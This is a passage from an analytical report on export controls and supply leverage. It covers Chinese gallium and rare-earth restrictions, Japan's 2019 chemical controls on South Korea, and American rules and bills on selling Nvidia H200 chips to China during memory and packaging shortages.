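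Gallium is in severe shortage outside China. According to Kitco's *Niche metals test West's resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026), the market-data company S&P Global expects non-Chinese producers to have capacity for only 20 tonnes a year by the end of 2026, about 678 tonnes short of demand. Foreign demand is therefore about 58 tonnes a month, almost ten times what China exported in May. One month's exports may be unusual, and buyers also have stocks and recycled metal. Even so, it is plausible that some users are going without gallium as well as paying more.

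### What happened in the United States

American use did not fall after the controls began, at least up to the end of 2025.

| United States | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal imports, tonnes | 8.9 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 25.0 |
| Reported consumption, tonnes | 17.1 | 19.7 | 17.8 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Average import price per kilogram | $277 | $432 | $365 | $439 | $580 |
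| Users' stocks at year end, tonnes | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

American gallium imports more than doubled in 2025, although China's ban on exports to the United States was in force for most of the year. In the previous four years, Canada, Japan and Germany had together supplied two-thirds of American imports, and China 18 per cent. But Germany no longer makes primary gallium, Canada isn't among the countries that do, and Japan makes about 3 tonnes. Most of the metal from these countries must have come from recycling, old stocks or Chinese gallium that they had refined further. The ban could therefore fail while China still controlled nearly all new gallium.

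Recycling also helped. Making gallium arsenide devices leaves a lot of scrap, and a plant in New York recovers high-purity gallium from it. In 2024 American users consumed almost 8 tonnes more gallium than the country imported as metal, and recycled scrap probably supplied most of the difference. Nobody in the United States recovers gallium from discarded products. Each contains so little that recycling them is hard to scale up, according to Argus, although higher prices are making some projects worthwhile.

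Flat consumption doesn't prove that American industry was unharmed. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell from 424 tonnes in 2022 to 110 tonnes in 2025, but most of the drop came in 2023, when the licensing rules were in force for only five months, so other causes probably mattered more than the rules. The average import price is also an imperfect guide because it mixes grades, and USGS (2025) estimated that refined gallium cost more than twice as much as the unrefined metal in 2024. These figures also end before prices rose most steeply, in 2026.

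### The 2025 rare-earth licences

China used a similar position more widely in April 2025, when it required export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and heat-resistant coatings. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. By November 2026 yttrium, which protects jet engine parts from heat, cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America and $9 in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). Japan is the largest user outside China of dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026) reports Fastmarkets' finding that China had exported no oxide of either metal to Japan in 2026. The American maker of samarium-cobalt magnets says the country's defence industry has two to three years' supply of samarium left,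 according to Dagens PS's *Metallen som är 346 gånger dyrare i USA än i Kina*. The licences also gave China bargaining power, which helped it end the American restriction on design software and, later in 2025, win the pause in the rule on blacklisted firms' subsidiaries.

### Japan's controls on South Korea

Japan tested the same kind of leverage on a much smaller scale in 2019. From 4 July, it required exporters to get a separate licence for each contract to sell hydrogen fluoride, certain photoresists or fluorinated polyimides to South Korea. Each licence could take about 90 days, whereas exporters had previously used licences that covered many sales. Japan cited weaknesses in South Korea's handling of sensitive goods, but South Korea called the measure retaliation for South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

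Chip factories use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean wafers. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, and the controls covered the kind made for EUV machines. Fluorinated polyimides are mainly used in displays, for example as the clear film on some folding phones. None of the three materials was scarce, and the raw material for hydrogen fluoride is a common mineral. Japanese firms' advantage was making the chemicals extremely pure and consistent.

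The Korea International Trade Association calculated that Japan supplied about 94 per cent of South Korea's imports of fluorinated polyimide in the first five months of 2019, 92 per cent of its photoresist and 44 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride. Trade fell by far the most in hydrogen fluoride, the product with the lowest Japanese share. Japanese customs recorded no exports of it to South Korea in August 2019, and South Korea's imports of it from Japan fell 86 per cent, from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020. Imports of Japanese photoresist and fluorinated polyimide held up, though the trade category for photoresist includes many kinds that the controls didn't cover.

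Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix reported stopping a production line for lack of the chemicals. Memory chips were in surplus in 2019, so both companies had finished chips to sell and less reason to run every line at full speed. Chip output that year is therefore a poor measure of the harm a complete cutoff would have done.

### How South Korea replaced the chemicals

Hydrogen fluoride was the easier chemical to replace. South Korean firms already got more than half of their hydrogen fluoride imports from elsewhere, and domestic companies could purify it. One of them, Soulbrain, had expanded its production of the high-purity liquid by January 2020, and SK Materials began mass-producing the gas that June. Chipmakers still had to check that each new supply didn't damage wafers, but they could start using it in less demanding steps while they tested it on the most delicate ones.

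EUV photoresist took much longer to replace. Its chemistry affects the shape of every printed line, so engineers who change the resist may also have to adjust the exposure and etching steps. Samsung could obtain some from Belgium, where the Japanese company JSR had a joint venture. Those shipments weren't exports from Japan, so the Japanese government couldn't subject them to export licensing. Samsung reportedly didn't use EUV resist from Dongjin Semichem, a South Korean company, in production until late 2022.

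Japan also granted licences. It approved the first shipment of photoresist in August 2019 and eased the procedure for that product in December. It was slower to approve hydrogen fluoride, and approved the chip-grade liquid only in November. Photoresist imports held up mainly because Japan allowed them, so they don't show that Samsung could have managed without them.

| | Hydrogen fluoride | EUV photoresist | Gallium |
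|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative suppliers at the start | Several, including South Korean firms | Very few, one in Belgium | Almost none for new metal |
| Time to replace | About a year for many uses | More than three years | Several years to build refining capacity |
| Stocks | Some | Some, but resist deteriorates in storage | About two months' use held by American users |
| Licences granted | Few at first | Yes, within about a month | Some, but far below foreign demand |
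| Result | Imports from Japan collapsed and chip production continued | Imports continued | A large price gap and scarcity outside China |

Japan's hydrogen fluoride exporters lost most of their South Korean business, even though Japan had a far smaller share of hydrogen fluoride than of photoresist. A prediction based on market share alone would have been wrong. Samsung and its competitors could buy hydrogen fluoride from other suppliers, and the delays gave them a reason to switch. In 2022 South Korea was still buying only about $8 million of Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Japan lifted the special restrictions in March 2023.

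### Does using the leverage destroy it?

In *The Burn and the Choke*, published by the defence website War on the Rocks, Alvin Camba (2026) argues that China can use its power over minerals effectively only once, whereas American power over semiconductors lasts. He compares the two by durability, how hard the input is to replace, precision, the response each control provokes, and how long the controlling country can bear the costs. He says high mineral prices bring investment in new mines and refineries. The processing methods are old and widely known, and other countries didn't use them mainly because Chinese supply was cheap. China's polluting refineries also face rising costs. US chip controls can target exact performance levels, and new generations of chips keep renewing the American advantage.

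His main historical example is the 2010 dispute between China and Japan. Rare-earth prices rose, tenfold by some estimates, and Japan found other suppliers and paid for new capacity. South Korea's response to the 2019 controls fits this pattern, and hydrogen fluoride may be the best example of leverage that disappears when a government uses it.

Investment in gallium has followed too. Australia and the United States pledged more than $3.5 billion in April 2026 for critical minerals projects, including gallium. S&P Global counts eight announced projects that could raise non-Chinese output from about 5 tonnes a year to 386 tonnes by 2030. Buyers outside China would then depend on China for 65 per cent of their supply, down from about 97 per cent at the end of 2026.

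That change would weaken China more than the drop in its share may suggest. If gallium were as hard to replace as financial services are in Clayton and colleagues' formula for import prices, a fall in China's share from 97 to 65 per cent would reduce the price factor from about 90 to under 4. Nobody has estimated the elasticity of substitution for gallium, so these figures show only the direction and rough scale of the fall. Even a modest supply from outside China could cover the most important uses, such as radar.

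The first evidence against Camba is how slowly this is happening. China still made 98.9 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, two years after the licensing began, according to the consultancy Project Blue. Demand is also growing. If the 386 tonnes cover 35 per cent of demand outside China in 2030, that demand will be about 1,100 tonnes, and foreign buyers will still need more than 700 tonnes from China, slightly more than in 2026. Jack Bedder, Project Blue's founder, expects dependence to fall significantly within five years but thinks ending it is much less realistic.

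Japan's experience since 2010 also counts against the claim that mineral leverage works only once. Japan had 15 years and strong reasons to prepare, but still went without Chinese dysprosium and terbium oxide in 2026. It had diversified mainly its supply of light rare earths, which are easier to obtain, and still depended on Chinese refineries for the heavy ones. According to Shanghai Metals Market, new heavy rare-earth projects in France and Namibia and an expansion by the Australian producer Lynas are not due to reach commercial scale until 2027 or 2028. Camba acknowledges that heavy rare earths will take longer, but much of China's leverage over a buyer that can't make its magnets comes from that delay.

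Gallium and yttrium prices contradict his claim that mineral controls lack precision because they raise costs for China's own manufacturers. He cites a 40 per cent rise in the Chinese price of neodymium-praseodymium, the main magnet material, in August 2025. The opposite has happened with gallium and yttrium, because metal that can't leave China stays on the Chinese market, and manufacturers there pay a small fraction of what foreign rivals pay. Licensing also lets officials choose who gets supplies, as when China halted gallium sales to Japan in 2026 and later resumed them.

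Camba also treats the two countries' responses to controls unequally. He counts Western investment in refineries as a loss of Chinese leverage, but describes China's efforts to replace American technology as costly and dependent on American chips. Chinese firms' spending on permitted American chips does help pay for the next generation, but the money they can't spend abroad goes to Chinese suppliers. Judging by Chinese toolmakers' growing share of their home market, China has replaced foreign chipmaking tools faster than the rest of the world has replaced Chinese gallium.

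Camba's argument is stronger for EUV machines, which China still can't make. They remain a source of leverage because they are extraordinarily hard to copy, but some semiconductor inputs are easier to replace. South Korean firms replaced one semiconductor chemical in about a year. The time a buyer needs to find, build and approve another supply predicts how long leverage lasts better than whether the input is a mineral or a technology.

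Camba also asks which side would last longer if both applied their controls fully. Beijing has mostly used its mineral controls for bargaining, and Camba agrees that the 2025 restrictions won an American concession. Temporary suspensions give foreign users some relief without removing the threat, so China can use the same restriction in several rounds of talks. Each round strengthens the case for supply from outside China, but most of the new refineries are still years away.

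### Keeping new refineries in business

New producers could lose most of their revenue if China sells freely again. Metlen, a Greek company, plans to make 50 tonnes of gallium a year by 2027 or 2028. That output would bring in $120 million a year at $2,400 a kilogram, but less than $15 million at the Chinese price. China has around 700 tonnes of idle capacity that it could use to push prices down, and Bedder says new Western projects will struggle to match China's costs. A lender therefore can't rely on today's price when deciding whether to finance a refinery.

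Governments can reduce that risk by guaranteeing a minimum price. The US Defense Department has guaranteed MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. Prices outside China fell below that floor in the third quarter of 2026, and the company recorded $8.1 million in price protection income. A consultant at CRU, which analyses metals markets, thinks new gallium and germanium producers will probably need similar support.

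Such a guarantee for gallium would cost little for a group of rich countries. If governments promised $1,000 a kilogram for all 386 tonnes that S&P Global expects by 2030, and the world price fell to the current Chinese level, they would pay about $275 million a year. But they would have to keep paying in years when Chinese gallium was cheap and easy to buy. If they stopped, the new refineries could close as the German and Hungarian ones did, and China would regain the leverage it had in 2023.

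## American rules that make shortage a ground for refusing exports

American law has long treated scarcity at home and supply abroad as separate questions. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the government restrict exports to protect the economy from an "excessive drain of scarce materials", which lawyers call short-supply controls. For national security controls, the act required officials to consider whether the barred country could get enough comparable goods elsewhere, known as the foreign-availability test. In January 2026 the Commerce Department brought scarcity into its rules on AI chips by requiring companies that want to sell Nvidia's H200 processor to China to certify that American buyers will not face a shortage.

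### Scarcity at home and supply abroad

The Nixon administration put a short-supply control on soybeans in June 1973, under an earlier act with the same purpose. Prices had roughly tripled in a year, so it stopped exports. Within days it began licensing sellers to ship half of the soybeans they had already contracted to sell abroad, and it dropped the controls that autumn, when a large harvest came in. The embargo hit Japan, an ally that bought most of its soybeans from the United States. The legal case did not depend on whether Japan could find soybeans elsewhere, because the aim was to keep American soybeans at home. Japan later helped to finance soybean farming in Brazil, which is now the largest exporter.

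The foreign-availability test does not depend on domestic conditions. Under Part 768 of the export regulations, officials assess whether the target country can actually get enough of an item of comparable quality from non-American sources to make the American control ineffective. In terms of the loss formula, they ask whether outside supply and substitutes cover what the buyer would otherwise have bought. If they did, the 1979 act allowed the president to keep the control for up to 18 months while he tried to bring the outside supply into the coalition by persuading the other suppliers' governments to stop the sales.

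In 2015 the Commerce Department applied this test to plasma etching machines, which are used to make chips, after a petition from SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association. It found that a Chinese company, which the industry identified as AMEC of Shanghai, could supply comparable machines in sufficient quantity, and it lifted the control on American ones. The test did not require evidence that the machines were plentiful in the United States. In October 2023 the government reimposed controls on some advanced etching machines.

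The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 replaced most of the 1979 act. Its statement of policy says that unilateral controls on goods widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective. The statement does not list domestic scarcity among the general purposes of export controls, but the act requires officials to refuse a licence if the export would seriously harm the defence industry, for example by making an item the military needs harder to get. Some older short-supply controls remain in the regulations, such as those on unprocessed western red cedar from public land.

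The rules on advanced chipmaking also retain a weaker form of the foreign-availability test. Officials review an application case by case if an unrestricted foreign-made item "performs the same function" as the American one. The test does not depend on how many of the foreign items the buyer could get, and meeting it gives the applicant only a chance of a licence.

### The January 2026 rule on the H200

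The H200 is the best processor in Nvidia's Hopper generation, and Nvidia now also sells two later generations, Blackwell and Rubin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and similar or weaker chips to China. It took effect on 15 January. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, said in its announcement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

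To qualify for the easier review, an exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that the sales will not divert foundry capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for American users. An H200 sale that delayed an American customer's Blackwell order would violate the certification, even if no American wanted an H200.

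The rule also caps the total computing power of H200s exported to China at half that of the H200s shipped to American customers since the product's launch. The rule's introduction states the cap in units shipped, which is equivalent when every chip has the same performance. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had sold about 4 million Hopper processors. That total included older H100s and sales outside the United States, so the cap on H200s for China must have been well below 2 million. It will rise only slowly because American customers have moved on to newer chips.

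Other conditions concern security:

- Exporters must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use.
- Chinese buyers must screen their own customers to keep barred users from renting the chips remotely, and exporters must list intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
- Buyers who rent out computing power may not pass on the parameters of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission.
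- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment in the United States.

Exports to China from any country other than the United States still face a presumption of denial, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. A presidential proclamation issued the day after BIS released the rule puts a 25 per cent tariff on advanced chips that enter the country on their way to foreign customers (Mondaq, *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

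### Moolenaar's argument about memory

John Moolenaar of the House committee on China welcomed the supply certification but doubted that exporters could meet it while memory was scarce. In a letter to the commerce secretary, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), he noted that the H200 and the latest Blackwell processors both use HBM3E. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia would have to make the rest with memory that American customers could otherwise use.

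The missing 1.3 million chips, at 141 gigabytes each, would need about 183 million gigabytes of HBM3E. That is about 6 per cent of the world's estimated output of usable HBM in 2026, and enough for some 640,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 processors. These figures are upper bounds, because the rule's cap would have stopped Nvidia from filling all the Chinese orders. The argument also doesn't apply to chips already in stock, because nobody can reuse their memory.

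The letter does point towards a gap in the rule. The clause on diverted capacity protects American users of every company's chips, but it mentions only foundries, and HBM comes from memory makers. The clause on delays applies whatever the cause, including a lack of memory, but only to the exporter's own orders. If H200 production took HBM3E that AMD or Google would have put into chips for American customers, neither clause would clearly apply.

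Moolenaar still opposes easing the shortage with Chinese memory. In July, he and a Democratic colleague urged the commerce secretary not to authorise American purchases of it, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026).

### Does an H200 for China cost an American buyer a chip?

Gregory Allen of CSIS argues in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that many more customers have wanted Nvidia's chips since 2022 than TSMC could supply. In his view, every chip that Nvidia might have sold to China would therefore have meant one fewer for a customer elsewhere, often in the United States. In the invented example, other buyers likewise take the 25 units that the target can no longer get during the shortage.

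The size of the trade-off depends on which scarce inputs the products share.

| Input | H200 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC, 5-nanometre family | TSMC, 5-nanometre family | TSMC, 3-nanometre family |
| Memory | HBM3E | HBM3E | HBM4 |
| Packaging | CoWoS with a full silicon interposer | CoWoS with small silicon bridges | CoWoS with small silicon bridges |

H200s and Blackwell processors need many of the same manufacturing inputs. A Blackwell processor has two large logic dies, while an H200 has one. The B300, a Blackwell model, also has about twice as much memory as an H200, so making two H200s takes roughly the wafers and memory of one B300. Packaging lines are less interchangeable because the two kinds of processor use different versions of CoWoS packaging. The versions involve different steps but share some tools and staff.

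Rubin shares less production capacity with the H200, but there is still some overlap. TSMC can convert 5-nanometre lines to 3-nanometre production because the two use mostly the same equipment, and memory makers can shift some capacity between HBM3E and HBM4. An H200 ordered today may therefore deprive an American buyer of a newer chip several months later, after the factories have had time to switch.

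Nvidia told Reuters that licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its ability to supply American customers, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. FX Leaders' *Nvidia (NVDA) China Sales Face Headwinds* reports that Huang acknowledged the memory shortage in January but said Nvidia was protected as the only buyer of HBM4. Exclusive HBM4 supply would help Rubin customers but would not provide any HBM3E for Blackwell.

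Nvidia's best evidence is its inventory. It had 700,000 H200s in storage at the end of 2025, and probably would not have if American customers had badly wanted them at its price, although it may have held some back in the hope of Chinese sales. Its claim is harder to accept for new chips, which need new wafers, memory and packaging. In March 2026 Huang said Nvidia was restarting H200 production for Chinese customers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026).

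Nvidia may have had spare HBM3E under long-term contracts as it moved towards Rubin, or it may have been able to buy more wafers without delaying its other products. Nobody outside the company can check, because it does not publish how it divides its supplies. Even if it kept every promise to its American customers, it might have outbid AMD or Google for the same inputs. Allen's argument is therefore strong for new H200s made when HBM3E or packaging is scarce, and weak for old ones that American buyers have chosen not to buy.

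### What reached China in 2026

Nvidia's H200 shipments to China began slowly. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Gets US License For Small Amount of H200 Exports To China* reports that Nvidia had a licence for small amounts by late February but no revenue from it. By May, Washington had approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips, apparently per company. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, none had received any, and the companies had held off after guidance from Beijing. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that the first chips had gone out by the end of August.

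Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October, about 2 per cent of its revenue. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The company gave no reason. At the time, it was under scrutiny in Washington over Huang's relationship with a woman whom American authorities had linked to Chinese intelligence.

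Most of the H200s intended for China may never have entered the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two people who said about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Beijing had approved only limited imports because it did not want to depend more on American technology.

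The figure of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the reported price of about $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy only about 90,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted the rest as sales, or the sources may have overstated the stock. If the sources were right, the chips in Hong Kong contain as much memory as almost 300,000 B300s, and neither American nor Chinese developers are using it.

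The supply certification does not appear to have been the main obstacle. Washington approved the ten companies while all three HBM makers were effectively sold out, so officials evidently did not consider the memory shortage a sufficient reason to refuse. The certification also does not cover chips that need no licence. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, which complies with the export rules but also needs wafers and memory.

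### A right of first refusal for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act would go further than the January rule by letting American customers claim chips before an exporter could sell them to China. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren sponsored it, and the Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* lists what exporters would have to certify:

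- They had offered American buyers first refusal.
- They had no backlog of American orders and did not expect the export to create one.
- They were not offering foreign customers better prices or terms.
- Foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside their home market.

A separate version introduced that November set out how first refusal would work. The exporter would have to give at least 15 business days' public notice and prefer American buyers who could complete the purchase within 15 days (Smith, 2025, *Senate Bipartisan Bill Proposes US Access to Advanced AI Chips*). This would let American companies test an exporter's claim that no American buyer wanted the chips. Under the January rule, BIS can check the exporter's figures, but the exporter does not have to offer the chips publicly.

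While American demand exceeds supply, first refusal would work much like an export ban, because some American company would usually take the chips. Once supply caught up, Nvidia could sell the chips American companies didn't want to China with a licence. The condition about competition abroad would still apply, because it protects American companies from Chinese rivals whether or not chips are scarce.

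That condition supports the charge in Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) that the bill is protectionist. The magazine also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study finding that export controls cut the market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion. That is weak evidence against giving American customers first refusal, because a supplier that loses a Chinese order to a waiting American customer still makes a sale. Nvidia said the bill was trying "to solve a problem that does not exist".

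Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final fiscal 2026 defence law. Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House support, according to Eastland. The January rule then adopted a similar supply certification but not the right of first refusal. As of early December 2026, the Act is still not law and is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders have cleared for this year's defence package.

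Banks now backs one of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, regardless of how many chips American buyers could get. A version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January would also let Congress stop individual licences, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). When Huang told senators on 3 December that the best chips should go to American companies, Banks asked why Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting a bill that would have required that.

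### If the shortage ended

An end to the shortage would separate the objections to H200 exports that depend on supply from those that do not.

| Condition or objection | If supply became plentiful |
|---|---|
| Exports must not delay American orders | Easy to meet |
| Exports must not divert foundry capacity from American users | Easy to meet |
| China may get at most half as much H200 computing power as American customers | Still applies |
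| Customer checks, limits on remote access and laboratory tests | Still apply |
| H200s would strengthen China's military or its AI developers | Unchanged |

Critics of the sales have made the last objection without mentioning scarcity, and more HBM or CoWoS capacity would not resolve their concerns. In an earlier letter, Moolenaar (2025) warned against giving China potentially millions of chips that were generations ahead of its own. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Warren told Huang at the December hearing that the Chinese military should not be able to use American AI technology against the United States.

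If the shortage ended, the supply certification would no longer hold back any exports, and Nvidia could supply China with as many H200s as the cap and Beijing allowed. That would make their objection more pressing, as in the invented example.

Shortage rules such as a right of first refusal give American buyers a claim on chips bound for China, whereas a ban on sales to China leaves Nvidia free to offer the chips to a customer in Europe or the Gulf. Shortage rules also allow sales to China later, which may give Chinese companies less reason to replace American suppliers than a permanent ban would. But a buyer who loses access in every shortage still has some reason to look for other suppliers.

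A shortage rule can also work when the buyer has other suppliers. If Huawei could make all the processors China wanted, refusing H200 licences would deny China very little, but it would still leave more HBM3E for American buyers.
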